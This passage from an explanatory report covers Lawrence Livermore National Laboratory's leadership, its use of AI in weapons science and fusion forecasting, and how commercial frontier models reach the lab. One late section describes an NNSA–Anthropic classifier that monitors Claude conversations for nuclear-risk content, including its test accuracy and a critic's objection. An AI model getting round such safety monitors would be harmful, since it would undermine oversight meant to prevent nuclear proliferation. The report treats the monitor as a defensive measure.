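# Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's leaders on AI, national security and strategic stability

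## The laboratory, its policy center and their leaders

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is a US government research center in Livermore, California, east of San Francisco Bay. It opened in 1952 as the country's second nuclear weapons design laboratory, meant to compete with Los Alamos in New Mexico, and nuclear warheads are still its main work. Its staff also work on fusion, biological defense and supercomputing, and now use artificial intelligence in much of that work. The laboratory also houses a small policy institute, the Center for Global Security Research (CGSR), where officials, scholars and scientists discuss, among other things, how AI may affect nuclear deterrence.

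Kim Budil, a physicist, has directed the laboratory since March 2021. Brad Roberts, a former Pentagon official, has led the center since 2015. Budil sees AI mostly as a tool of weapons science, while Roberts sees it mostly as a new factor in relations between nuclear-armed states.

### Who owns the laboratory and who runs it

The federal government owns Livermore, and Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC (LLNS), a company formed for the purpose, runs it under contract. The laboratory is a federally funded research and development center. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* (2021) describes such centers as owned by the government and run by contractors, including universities. The University of California, which founded the laboratory and ran it alone until 2007, is now a partner in LLNS with the engineering firm Bechtel and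 others. The university still takes part in oversight through the LLNS Board of Governors, as ExecutiveGov noted in August 2026.

The contractor works for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026) describes as a "semiautonomous" agency inside the Department of Energy. NNSA maintains the US nuclear stockpile, works against the spread of nuclear weapons and supplies the Navy's reactors. Federal employees do very little of the weapons work. NNSA relies on its contractors to make or buy thousands of parts for the stockpile, according to Congress's audit office, GAO (2025).

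Livermore has grown quickly. In March 2022 it had nearly 8,200 employees and a budget of about $2.8 billion. By July 2026 it had about 9,000 employees and a budget of more than $3.25 billion a year, according to the speakers' list for the UC Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation's *Public Policy and Nuclear Threats Boot Camp*. UC Davis' *Kim Budil*, an undated biography, gives the same number of employees but a budget of more than $3.5 billion. In February 2025 about half of the employees had been at the laboratory for five years or less, according to Budil's *Testimony before the Energy Subcommittee* (2025), a written statement to the House of Representatives.

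In the same testimony Budil named the two warhead programs for which Livermore is the responsible design agency. The W80-4 will arm an air-launched cruise missile and the W87-1 an intercontinental ballistic missile. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Table* (2025) shows how fast funding priorities can change. Livermore had $271 million for the W87-1 and $153 million for the W80-4 in fiscal 2025, and the president requested $128 million and $112 million for fiscal 2026. Funding for a third warhead, for a new sea-launched cruise missile, was $12.8 million in fiscal 2025, and the request for fiscal 2026 was $81.2 million.

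### Stockpile stewardship

The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in September 1992. Until then, a design laboratory could test directly whether a weapon worked by exploding one underground in Nevada. Since then, Livermore and its sister laboratories have had to vouch for warheads without explosive tests. Most of those warheads are decades old, and their materials change with age. Replacing a worn part also raises a problem, because the new part may differ slightly from the one in the tested design.

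The government's stockpile stewardship program, which dates from 1995, is meant to keep nuclear weapons safe and reliable through simulation and laboratory experiments, without explosive tests. Engineers inspect warheads from the stockpile. Experimenters investigate parts of the physics, for example by studying how plutonium ages or by running "subcritical" experiments, which use plutonium but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. Computer codes then combine these findings with records of the old explosive tests to predict how the whole weapon would behave, though no experiment now checks that prediction from end to end.

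The work leads up to a yearly assessment of the stockpile. The directors of Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, the third NNSA laboratory, share the duty of giving it to the president through the secretaries of energy and defense. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Kimberly S. Budil* (2022), the assessment covers the safety, security and effectiveness of the weapons, and whether confidence in them can last without a nuclear test.

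This is why computing matters so much to Livermore, and why AI matters more to it than to most research institutions. In her testimony, Budil called the ability to run large three-dimensional simulations routinely "essential for sustaining an aging stockpile" and for certifying modernized weapons. The El Capitan supercomputer exists largely for such simulations, and the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser, supplies experimental data to compare with them. She said Livermore was using AI and machine learning to make simulation models more predictive and to help design new materials, including explosives. At the hearing itself, she told the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee that "AI is really transforming everything we think about science" (transcript, *From Transformative Science to Technological Breakthroughs*, 2025).

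Faster predictions are most useful where experiments are scarce, but wrong predictions are also hardest to catch there. A weapons laboratory that adopts a new design tool can't check its results as an airline eventually does, by flying the aircraft, so it needs other grounds for trusting them.

In a 2026 report summarized by the Congressional Research Service, the Senate Armed Services Committee directed NNSA to brief the defense committees on the use of AI in weapons design and stockpile stewardship. The committee also asked for a briefing on readiness to resume explosive testing. Members of both houses raised US testing policy at hearings that spring. The political premise of stewardship, that the United States will not conduct explosive tests, is therefore under discussion while the methods of stewardship are changing.

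### Kim Budil and the powers of a director

Budil has spent most of her working life at Livermore. According to UC Davis' *Ph.D. Alumna to Lead Livermore Lab*, she came as a graduate student in the 1980s, earned her doctorate in engineering and applied science in 1994 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. She researched high-power lasers, a field connected to nuclear weapons. Large lasers can heat and compress small samples until they briefly resemble the matter inside a nuclear explosion, and the government began paying for such lasers at Livermore in the 1970s partly for that reason.

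She has also worked outside the laboratory. She twice took assignments in Washington, one of them as senior adviser to the Energy Department's under secretary for science. Later, as the University of California's vice president for national laboratories, she led the university's oversight of Livermore, Los Alamos and Lawrence Berkeley. She then returned to Livermore to run its weapons program. According to Defense Daily's *Budil Will Be Director of Livermore Nuke Lab in California*, that post put her in charge of the W80-4 and the W87-1.

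The chair of LLNS announced Kim Budil's appointment as director in January 2021. Budil is the 13th director and the first woman in the job. ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Kim Budil selected as director of Lawrence Livermore Lab* (2021) notes that the director is also president of LLNS. This matters for reading her public statements, because it means she heads a contractor. She advises the people who make nuclear policy but is not a government official who makes it herself.

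Budil has wide authority inside the laboratory. She sets its scientific direction, answers for its programs and represents it to the Energy Department, NNSA and industry. Livermore was able, for instance, to set up its own AI Innovation Incubator, an internal hub that coordinates spending on AI and seeks outside partners. A director can also decide that the laboratory should move faster, and Budil talks about pace more than any other theme. "We need to shift into a new gear," she told Haelle (2026) in *Kim Budil*, a *Scientific American* interview, arguing that the United States no longer leads every field it works in.

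She has little power over decisions that need federal money or a change of policy. Before Livermore could start planning a new complex of about 1,000 offices, with extra space for classified work, the Energy Department had to approve the need for it, which it did in January 2025. An upgrade of the National Ignition Facility's laser had to get the same approval a few months earlier. Congress then decides on funding. For fiscal 2027, NNSA asked for $32.8 billion. By mid-July 2026, the House Appropriations Committee had offered $27.1 billion, and its Senate counterpart had not yet produced a bill.

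The government can also halt existing work. At the February 2025 hearing, Budil told members that a $7 million project on the resilience of the electric grid had lost its funding on January 28, eight days after a new administration took office. The project used a test site called Skyfall, where engineers connect real grid hardware to computer models to see how it holds up under a simulated cyberattack. A second project, worth about $1 million, helped other countries with tasks such as handling seized nuclear material. It was on hold, and she did not know whether it would restart. Both sums are tiny for Livermore, but the cases show its director learning what the government has decided and reporting it, much as the head of any contractor would.

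Plutonium pits are the explosive cores of warheads. US law calls for NNSA to be able to make 80 a year as close to 2030 as possible, and a House bill would raise the goal to at least 180 by 2050. NNSA's plans for expansion include more plutonium research at Livermore. *Environmental group opposes increased plutonium research at LLNL* (Strzemp, 2026) reported on local opposition while NNSA's draft environmental impact statement was open for public comment. Budil's laboratory would do the research, but Washington sets the number of pits and makes the case for needing them.

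The yearly stockpile assessment is the only formal way for a director to give the president her technical opinion. That opinion is advice, so if the three directors lost confidence in a warhead, the president would decide whether to repair, retire or test it.

### The Center for Global Security Research

The Center for Global Security Research (CGSR) dates from 1996, and its *About* page describes it as a bridge between the science, technology and national security policy communities. Such a bridge is needed because the people who understand warheads and computer codes are seldom the people who write defense policy. The center is part of the laboratory director's office, according to a laboratory job notice, but all of its work is unclassified, so outsiders can take part and read the results.

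It invites speakers to Livermore so that staff can hear how policy is moving, gives analysis to the laboratory's leadership and to Washington, and tries to shape wider debate through workshops, commissioned research and publications. The main series, the Livermore Papers on Global Security, began in 2016; there are also shorter occasional papers, books and policy primers. On the Center for Global Security Research's *Thrust Areas* page the research falls under five themes:

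- rivalry and deterrence among the major powers
- new regional challengers
- "integrated" strategic deterrence
- long-term competitive strategy
- cooperative measures to reduce nuclear dangers

AI is not a theme of its own. It comes up as one technology among several that might upset relations the center already studies.

People also move between the center and government. Brian Radzinsky held a postdoctoral fellowship at CGSR, then advised the Pentagon's nuclear policy office from 2023 to 2026, where he led work on NATO nuclear deterrence for a time. He has since returned as a senior fellow, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Dr. Brian Radzinsky* page. Such moves give the center good access to current thinking in government. They also mean that many of its people have professional ties to the policies they examine.

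The center calls itself entirely nonpartisan, and there is no reason to doubt that it avoids favoring a political party. It does support deterrence, however. Its stated objectives include working out how the United States can deter its adversaries and improve its competitive position, so it is unlikely to make the strongest case for abolishing nuclear weapons.

### Brad Roberts

Roberts spent 12 years working mostly on weapons of mass destruction at the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organization in Virginia that works for the Pentagon. From April 2009 to March 2013, he was the Pentagon's deputy assistant secretary responsible for policy on nuclear weapons and missile defense. He directed the policy work on the Obama administration's review of missile defense and on its Nuclear Posture Review, which sets out what US nuclear weapons are for and what forces the country needs. He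 then oversaw the implementation of both reviews.

Much of the follow-up concerned allies. Roberts said one of the main commitments was to strengthen "extended deterrence", the promise to defend other countries with US forces, including nuclear forces if necessary. He led the American part of that effort in NATO and helped create new consultations with Japan and South Korea. After leaving government, he spent about 15 months at Stanford University, where he wrote *The Case for U.S. Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century*, a book whose title fairly describes his position.

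Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Roberts takes reins of Laboratory think tank* reports that Roberts, on arriving at Livermore, said he took the job to help "rebuild the bridge between the technical and policy worlds" and to start a national discussion of nuclear weapons and deterrence in the new century. He thought the national laboratories had lost some of their ability to serve the national interest since the Cold War, and he wanted Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia to bring policymakers a coherent technical message. He also wanted fresh thinking about new forms of strategic conflict, with closer study of adversaries' strategies alongside America's own. AI was not among these aims, but it would clearly fit within his interest in new forms of conflict.

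That article says Roberts started in late April 2015, but the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Brad Roberts* (2021), a short biography, says September. The laboratory's account is probably right, since it dates from his first months in the job. The biography also lists him as a member of the advisory group to US Strategic Command, the military command in charge of nuclear forces, so he stayed connected to the Pentagon after leaving it.

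As of December 2026, Roberts still appears to lead the center. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's staff list for the center names him as director and Michael Albertson, a former government specialist on Russia and arms control, as his deputy. The list is undated and may be out of date, but Albertson was still deputy director in July 2026, and neither the laboratory nor the press has named a successor to Roberts.

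### Strategic stability, and who speaks for whom

Much of CGSR's work concerns strategic stability. In the narrow sense, this is a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first in a crisis, because each knows that the other could absorb an attack and still retaliate. In a wider sense, the term also covers the incentive to race for new arms between crises, when one side's new weapon or sensor may persuade the other that it has to build something in reply. A technology can reduce one incentive and increase the other, which is part of why experts who use the same phrase often disagree about AI.

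They also speak with different authority. Budil is responsible for Livermore's work on AI and speaks in that role when she describes it to Congress. On what the country's nuclear policy should be, she is an influential adviser. Roberts once helped write that policy, but he now writes and organizes meetings as the head of a research center, and his arguments are not NNSA's position. The guests at a CGSR workshop speak for neither the laboratory nor the center. A summary of their discussion is good evidence of what a group of informed people thought at the time, and Livermore may or may not agree with it.

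## AI in Livermore's weapons science, and how its results are checked

At a technology fair in Washington in June 2025, Budil described three ways AI was changing science at Livermore. Researchers used to sift their data by hand and keep a few numbers, but now they can learn from all of it. AI can also control an experiment, analyze the results as they come in and choose what to try next. The third change, which she found especially exciting for national security, connects design and manufacturing. Engineers normally define a problem, design a solution and then make it. With AI and 3D printing, they can start anywhere in that cycle, for example with what a printer can make, and perhaps "come up with technology solutions you didn't even know existed," she said in Scripps News' *How AI is playing a major role in national security*.

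All of this gets Livermore its answers sooner, but it doesn't make them right. Because the laboratory no longer conducts nuclear tests, its methods are easier to judge in laser fusion, where it can still run the full experiment. In late 2022 a Livermore team used machine learning to forecast the result of a fusion experiment a few days before it took place, so the prediction can be compared with the outcome.

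### El Capitan

Most of this work depends on simulation, and Livermore's main machine for it, El Capitan, has a peak speed of 2.79 exaflops, or 2.79 billion billion calculations a second. That is about 22 times as fast as the previous machine, Sierra, which runs at 125 petaflops, according to the lab's *Lab at a Glance*. Budil said El Capitan has 45,000 graphics processors, the kind of chip that also trains and runs most AI models.

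The extra speed makes a once-rare calculation routine. In NTI's *Inside the Lab Powering U.S. National Security*, Budil said the machine allows "high-fidelity 3D full-system simulations at scale every day at quantity." Each simulation gives the code's prediction for one set of assumptions. Running hundreds with different assumptions shows how much the prediction depends on them and provides training data for machine-learning models.

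Before El Capitan moved to classified work, researchers from Livermore and two universities used the whole machine for a tsunami project. They calculated how movements of the ocean floor would show up at seafloor sensors and as waves, and stored the results. Because these calculations were done in advance, the system could work back from sensor readings to a wave forecast in less than 0.2 seconds, solving for a billion unknowns. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) notes in its annual report that much smaller computers can run the forecasting tool. Livermore's fusion researchers take a similar approach, but they usually query a neural network afterwards.

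### Robots, agents and a test vehicle

AI is well suited to choosing which new alloys to test, because there are far too many to try them all. Ten elements give 1,023 possible combinations, even before their proportions are varied. Livermore's Materials Acceleration Platform calculates which compositions and 3D-printing settings should meet a target, and researchers then make the promising alloys and measure their properties. In a newer system, robots design, build and test samples without human intervention. The laboratory wants such materials for hypersonic vehicles, fusion and nuclear weapons.

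Livermore researchers have also built a team of AI agents to automate experiments on a computer. The agents can set up a program on a supercomputer, fix it when it fails and tune it to run faster. The laboratory's *AI at LLNL* illustrates this with a hypothetical scaling study, in which the agents run the same program on 4 to 64 computing nodes to see how much the extra hardware helps. Experts guide the agents and validate their work. The laboratory presents this as a way to explore how much time agents could save, and gives no success rate.

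The laboratory has a more concrete result in manufacturing, where its machine-learning system inspects parts during 3D printing. The printing method, direct ink writing, builds a part from thin filaments of material. The system photographs each layer and measures the filaments, so it can detect a fault before the part leaves the machine. The team demonstrated it on a production-scale component too large for a conventional CT scan. The system measures geometry, which is easy to check with other instruments. It does not yet correct the printer by itself, but the laboratory hopes to add this ability later.

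The most public example of joining design to manufacturing is Aires Tide, a cone-shaped test vehicle 11 feet tall. Such a vehicle is launched into the atmosphere to measure the heat and vibration that a nuclear weapon would meet on the way to its target. Engineers from Livermore, Los Alamos, Sandia and an NNSA plant in Kansas City worked on it together. AI tools helped them lay out the inside, including the positions of sensors and power connections, and improve its resistance to heat and stress. Livermore used AI to optimize the payload and also contributed modeling and simulation. The team printed the metal body as seven nested pieces in less than six days.

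NNSA (2026) announced that the result was 15 times cheaper and seven times faster than traditional manufacturing. Sandia National Laboratories' *Aires Tide, a new concept for fast-tracked flight tests* gives five months for work that normally takes about two years, which is closer to five times faster. Neither release gives dollar costs.

NNSA reported two successful flight tests of Aires Tide in May 2026, with drops from 32,000 feet over Utah. Sandia says its May 19 test dropped a half-scale version from a balloon. A body falling from that height moves far more slowly than a warhead returning from space, so the drops gathered data and tested whether the vehicle held together, but did not yet test it against the severe heat of re-entry. Sandia calls Aires Tide a concept demonstrator that is not meant for production. It is good evidence that the laboratories can build test hardware quickly,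 but it provides little evidence on whether AI can help design the nuclear parts of a weapon.

### The fusion forecast of December 2022

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) at Livermore fires 192 laser beams into a metal cylinder the size of a pencil eraser. The heated cylinder fills with X-rays, which crush a tiny capsule of hydrogen fuel until its atoms fuse. By the National Academy of Sciences' definition, a shot achieves ignition when it produces more fusion energy than the laser delivered.

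For years the simulations were too optimistic. *Analysis of NIF scaling using physics informed machine learning*, a study by Los Alamos researchers, counted more than 120 attempts with frozen fuel over eight years. None ignited, and the neutron output was well below expectations. Estimates of the energy needed for ignition were first too low and later too high. The original prediction was 1 megajoule. In July 2022, *Quantification of Unknown Unknowns in Astronomy and Physics* put current estimates at roughly 5 to 10 megajoules, depending on the model. NIF ignited five months later with about 2 megajoules.

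Kelli Humbird, who leads the Livermore group behind the forecast, gave some of the reasons in Gizmodo's *Scientists Taught AI to Predict Nuclear Fusion Success*. Programmers simplify the physics so the computer can finish, and the simulation adds further errors. Real shots also differ from the plan, because the laser may not fire exactly as requested and capsules have small defects.

In August 2021 a shot came close to ignition, producing 1.35 megajoules of fusion energy from about 1.9 megajoules of laser energy. Livermore repeated the design several times and found that its performance was extremely sensitive to small differences. The repeat shots disappointed the experimenters, but they gave the forecasters a record they had lacked of how much one design varies from shot to shot. Kustowski, Gaffney and colleagues (2023) explain in *Machine Learning Enabled Quantitative Prediction* how they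 used this record to make a forecast.

1. They used about 30,000 simulations of an imploding capsule, varying eight inputs. The inputs stood for things that can go wrong but are hard to observe, such as uneven pressure, badly timed shocks and capsule material mixing into the fuel.
2. They trained a neural network to reproduce the simulated results, including the neutron yield, the temperature and the shape of the hot fuel. This network is a surrogate model, a fast imitation of a slow simulation. They needed it because the next step takes about a million evaluations.
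3. For the August 2021 shot and its repeats, they worked out which input values would make the surrogate match the real measurements. Each shot gave a range of plausible values, and together the shots gave a probability distribution for the faults to expect.
4. The next design had a thicker capsule and a more powerful laser pulse, so the surrogate had to change. Another 30,000 simulations could have taken too long, since the team might have only two weeks before a shot. It ran a few dozen at carefully chosen points and retrained the existing network on them, a technique called transfer learning.
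5. They passed the distribution of faults through the retrained network, which gave a range of possible energy yields for the new design.

The forecast is an average over the uncertain inputs. Let x stand for the eight inputs, D for the measurements from past shots and G(x) for the energy gain that the surrogate predicts, meaning fusion energy divided by laser energy. Then

P(G > 1 | D) = ∫ 1[G(x) > 1] p(x | D) dx

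Here p(x | D) is the distribution of faults from step 3, and 1[G(x) > 1] equals 1 if the gain is above one and 0 if it isn't. A computer can estimate the integral by drawing many values of x from the distribution and counting how many give a gain above one. If 502 out of 1,000 do, the estimated probability is 50.2%.

That was the team's figure for the new design, compared with 17.3% for the design of August 2021, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *High-performance computing, AI and cognitive simulation helped LLNL conquer fusion ignition*. The team also expected two to three times the energy of the 2021 record, and it showed its results to the laboratory's leaders a few days before the shot. On December 5, 2022, the laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, for a gain of about 1.5 and a yield 2.3 times the 2021 record.

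Other versions of the forecast give different figures. Kustowski and colleagues give 48% for the December shot and 7% for the older design. Gizmodo reported that a later paper in *Science* gives 74%. Humbird told Gizmodo that changes to the model's physics had raised its figure from 50% to 70%, so the 74% probably comes from a revised model run after the outcome was known. The team should be judged on the forecast near 50%, which the leaders saw before the shot.

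A single success can't show that a 50% forecast was accurate, since a failure would have fitted it about as well. The result does support the claim that the new design was better than the old one, because a success is nearly three times as likely at 50.2% as at 17.3%. The predicted range of yields was a harder test, and the real yield fell inside it. After the first success, Humbird said that "one good prediction doesn't validate a model" and asked for further checks. Kustowski and colleagues report that later shots with the same laser energy also agreed with their predictions.

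Annie Kritcher's team designed the shot using conventional simulations, which suggested the thicker capsule. Machine learning was not used to design it, but gave the laboratory a better estimate of its chances. The forecasters have since begun using the method to choose between designs. In one comparison of three untested designs, Kustowski and colleagues estimated chances of ignition of 74%, 83% and 93%, and the best design was the one whose predicted results varied least.

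By June 2025, NIF had passed the ignition threshold eight times, and the latest shot had released 8.6 megajoules from just over 2 megajoules of laser energy. Budil thought the laboratory would probably have reached its fusion goals without AI, but too slowly to be useful. She still thought each success had involved "a soupcon of luck".

### Trusting a prediction without a full test

The fusion forecast could go wrong in several ways, some much easier to detect than others. One of the easier problems to detect is a surrogate that copies the simulation poorly, because researchers can run more simulations and compare the results. Livermore was working on this problem well before the ignition shot. *Parallelizing Training of Deep Generative Models on Massive Scientific Datasets* (2019) aimed to build a fast surrogate for NIF experiments that could predict images as well as single numbers. *Scalable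 Topological Data Analysis and Visualization for Evaluating Data-Driven Models* (2019) applied a method of evaluating such models to a NIF surrogate that reproduced X-ray images from several angles. Both papers are old by the field's standards, but surrogates still need to be checked against simulations.

The inputs may also be uncertain. Uncertainty quantification includes estimating how much error this could cause in a prediction, as in steps 3 and 5 of the forecast. Gaffney, Humbird and colleagues point out in *Data-driven Prediction of Scaling and Ignition of Inertial Confinement Fusion Experiments* that this is hard to do well at NIF because experiments are few, instruments don't capture everything and each shot varies randomly.

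The worst case is a simulation that leaves out physics that matters. If 30,000 simulations all omit the same effect, they will agree with one another but all be wrong, and a surrogate trained on them will reproduce the error. Fitting the model to past shots may hide the problem, because the fit can adjust some other input to compensate. The model will then look accurate for the old design but may fail for a new one. This was a risk for the ignition forecast, which assumed that the faults seen in one design would follow the same pattern in the next. The team learned within days that the assumption had been good enough, but no experiment would show them whether such an assumption held for a warhead.

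Livermore therefore validates its weapons codes piece by piece, against NIF data and the records of old nuclear tests. For its two current warhead programs, the laboratory is also running full-system tests without a nuclear explosion, and hundreds of smaller tests. These checks can reveal errors in how a code treats one part of the physics, but they are less able to reveal errors in how the parts interact in a complete weapon, for which the newest direct evidence dates from 1992.

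This makes it important to stay close to designs that once worked. The W80-4 and the W87-1 both use tested nuclear designs, which is one reason the laboratory says they need no new nuclear tests. This restriction probably raises confidence in the warheads more than any machine-learning technique does, because it limits how far the codes must extrapolate beyond the evidence.

AI could weaken that protection. Livermore wants to be able to certify "novel systems" without testing, and Budil hopes that AI will find solutions nobody knew existed. A design tool that searches millions of options may well choose one unlike anything in the test record, where a model's errors are hardest to detect. This isn't a serious problem for an alloy or a flight vehicle, because engineers can build and test it. But for the nuclear part of a weapon, they have to rely more on simulation as designs become more original.

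Human review is the last check. The laboratory says that its computers and experiments inform the judgment of weapons experts, who remain responsible for the assessment. NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, likewise promised to keep "human judgment firmly at the center" when he announced Aires Tide. But experts also need a way to find out when they are wrong, and most of today's designers have never had a nuclear test to show them, since someone who joined Livermore at 25 in the year of the last U.S. test would now be about 59.

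Budil said fusion experiments are "a great way to test your people," because designers have to take in complicated models and a lot of data and then make a judgment. At NIF they find out whether the judgment was right. Designers have no better way to practice, though a person who is good at predicting how fusion capsules behave may be less good at predicting how warheads do.

### The Genesis Mission

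Aires Tide was also the first demonstration of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's program to speed up research by connecting AI, supercomputers and laboratory data. President Trump launched the program by executive order on November 24, 2025. Work on the vehicle had begun in October, before Genesis took it over.

Livermore scientists lead 10 of the program's Phase I projects and take part in 19 others led by partners. The 10 projects cover fusion, materials, biology, quantum technology, fundamental physics, supercomputing and Earth science. Most of this is open science, although methods for simulation and materials could easily be useful in weapons work too.

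The Genesis Mission aims to double the country's scientific productivity within a decade, but who pays for it is disputed. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, the Energy Department's under secretary for science and the program's leader, rejected reports that his office was diverting research money to it. Livermore has less at stake than many other laboratories. In fiscal 2024 it received $97 million from the department's Office of Science, about 3% of its funding, and more than $2.1 billion from NNSA's weapons programs. A cut to ordinary science grants would hurt some of its research groups but would hardly affect its main work.

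### Budil on nuclear testing

Budil's confidence in these methods shapes her view of nuclear testing. In the June 2025 interview she said that in 30 years of stockpile stewardship the laboratories had seen no technical need to resume testing. She thought better scientific tools were making such a need even less likely. Asked whether she would recommend resuming tests, she said no. She also called the taboo against testing good for the world and an advantage for the United States, which carried out many tests before it stopped.

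Her argument is convincing for warheads that stay close to tested designs, because every improvement in the codes and experiments adds to what the laboratory knows about them. It is weaker for the unfamiliar designs that AI may make possible. If the government wanted such a design in the stockpile, the tools that now reduce the need for nuclear testing could create a case for a nuclear test.

Budil said it was "very possible" that the government would direct the laboratories to conduct nuclear tests for reasons other than technical need, and that they stayed ready to do so, typically within two years and "with many caveats." A few months later, in late October 2025, President Trump ordered a resumption of nuclear testing ahead of talks with China's leader, Xi Jinping, SpaceWar reported.

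"Nuclear testing" can mean an underground explosion, a subcritical experiment or a flight of an unarmed missile. The United States had not given up the last two. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee was still asking NNSA how ready it was for explosive tests. If the president did mean an explosion, Budil's two-year estimate would put it in late 2027.

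## How commercial frontier models reach the laboratory

Livermore trains its own surrogate models and inspection systems, each for a narrow job. For chatbots, coding agents and other general tools, it relies on private companies' frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Budil told Haelle in June 2026 that such powerful technologies don't usually emerge "outside the government-funded sphere."

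Commercial frontier models reach Livermore in three ways. Companies let researchers try new models early, the laboratory gives its staff accounts on unclassified networks, and the three weapons laboratories share a model on a classified supercomputer. The route determines who can see the laboratory's data, who holds the model and how easily Livermore could lose access to it.

### Early access and the AI Jam

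Companies sometimes bring their newest models to Livermore's researchers to find out what the models can do, Budil told Scripps News in June 2025. In return they want feedback. They would also like much of the laboratory's scientific data, though she thinks they lack the expertise to use it. Livermore is also working on the software for AMD's chips, which El Capitan runs on, so that AMD can compete with Nvidia, the dominant supplier of AI chips.

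The Energy Department organized a large trial of this kind in early 2025, the 1,000 Scientist AI Jam, where scientists from several national laboratories tried frontier models on problems from their own research. Anthropic wanted them to test its Claude models at every stage of a project, from searching the literature to writing code and analyzing results, and said the feedback would help it improve Claude. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has a similar arrangement with the department. Scientists test its models on specialized problems and provide what OpenAI calls "structured feedback" for future systems.

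Early access can mean that scientists try a model that has just been released. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same week it brought the model to the Jam. The scientists saw the model's answers but did not receive the model itself, and Anthropic learned where they found it useful or wrong.

### OpenAI's models on Venado

On January 30, 2025, OpenAI announced a deal to put one of its "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Microsoft would help install it, and researchers at Livermore and Sandia would also have access, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). Los Alamos said at the time that it had already worked with OpenAI on AI safety and on assessing the reasoning of o1, the first model in the series.

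Los Alamos then moved Venado to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that by August 28 the machine was running o3, a later model in the same series. That was seven months after the deal, a long time when companies release new models every few months.

OpenAI's model runs on Venado itself, so researchers can ask it about classified work without sending their data to the company, as an ordinary chatbot would require. Budil said the three laboratories had "full access to the model." She also saw an advantage for OpenAI, which has less reason to worry about its trade secrets when the model runs behind the government's firewalls.

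She also expected OpenAI to learn from the arrangement, because the laboratories' unique data would help it improve the model. She did not explain how those lessons would leave a classified network. The laboratories could probably share some as general comments on what the model does badly, but the most useful examples may also be the most secret.

### Claude for the whole laboratory

In July 2025 Anthropic extended Claude for Enterprise, the version it sells to organizations, to all of Livermore. Anthropic put the number of users at about 10,000 scientists, researchers and staff. The laboratory had already run a pilot, and about 3,200 of its people had tried Claude, many of them at an event in March.

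Livermore's Claude service could take in hundreds of documents or more than 100,000 lines of code in a single query, according to Anthropic. It let the laboratory control each user's access and keep logs. The company said Claude was supporting teams that worked on fusion, 3D printing, biosecurity and the response to radiological or chemical releases. It called the pilot successful but published no measurements, so the announcement is better evidence of how widely Livermore wanted to use Claude than of how much Claude helped.

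Anthropic's description mentioned nuclear simulations and teams "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects," but left it unclear whether Claude would be used with classified data. FedScoop's *Anthropic makes generative AI widely available at major national lab* reported that Livermore would later get a version of Claude approved under FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the federal program that vets cloud services. The lab could use that version on more sensitive data, but only if the data was unclassified. The Claude accounts therefore could not replace a system like Venado for classified work.

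A hosted service also exposes more data to the company. Encryption protects a question in transit, but the servers running the model must decrypt it to answer. In May 2024, Sandia instead set up a separate copy of ChatGPT in its own section of Microsoft's cloud. According to Sandia Lab News, this let employees ask sensitive unclassified questions, and Sandia was the first site in the nuclear weapons complex to offer such a tool. Livermore has its own custom chatbot, LivChat, mentioned in an undated LLNL job advertisement, *Gen AI Engineer*.

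Anthropic hoped to do much more for the Energy Department. At the White House launch of the Genesis Mission, it announced a multi-year partnership that could affect all 17 national laboratories. The company said it "seeks to provide" Claude and a team of engineers, along with AI agents for the department's most important problems and software to connect Claude to scientific instruments. These were intentions, and the company itself wrote of "potential future arrangements." Within months, the president had ordered the government to stop using Anthropic's products.

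### A classifier for nuclear risk

Anthropic's work with NNSA started before any of these deployments. In April 2024, NNSA and the Energy Department's laboratories began testing a Claude model in a Top Secret environment to learn how such models might increase or reduce nuclear dangers. Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that President Biden called on the department and other agencies that October to run classified safety tests of AI. The tests had to be classified because a question meant to check whether a model reveals weapons secrets may itself reveal one.

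The partnership next produced a classifier, a separate AI system that reads conversations with Claude and sorts them into harmless and worrying ones. Sorting them is hard because students, doctors and reactor engineers all have good reasons to ask about nuclear physics. Anthropic built the classifier using risk indicators supplied by NNSA. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that the company began running it on a small part of Claude's traffic in August 2025.

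CDO Magazine's *Anthropic, NNSA Develop AI Tool to Flag Nuclear Risk Conversations* (2025) reported that the developers tested the classifier on 300 artificial prompts. It was right about 96% of the time. Anthropic said the classifier caught almost 95% of the harmful conversations and raised no false alarms. Those percentages imply that most of the prompts were harmful, which leaves perhaps 75 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 4% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of making no errors on 75 of them. Real users have far more harmless conversations than harmful ones, so false alarms could far outnumber real cases even at a much lower error rate, which made it sensible to start with limited traffic.

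Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called the project "security theater." She argued that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This is a good objection to any claim that the classifier stops Claude from leaking secrets. It is less convincing against the idea that a capable model could help someone assemble and understand public information. NNSA's experts are well placed to judge that danger, but outsiders can't settle the point because they can't see the indicators.

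It is unclear whether Livermore took part in NNSA's work with Anthropic on the classifier. Salem (2025) wrote in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool* that Anthropic was working with NNSA and the department's national laboratories, but public accounts don't name the laboratories. In its Genesis announcement, Anthropic listed the classifier and the introduction of Claude at Livermore as separate projects. Livermore would be an obvious choice because it designs nuclear weapons, but that is only a reason to suspect it was involved.

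### The order of February 27, 2026

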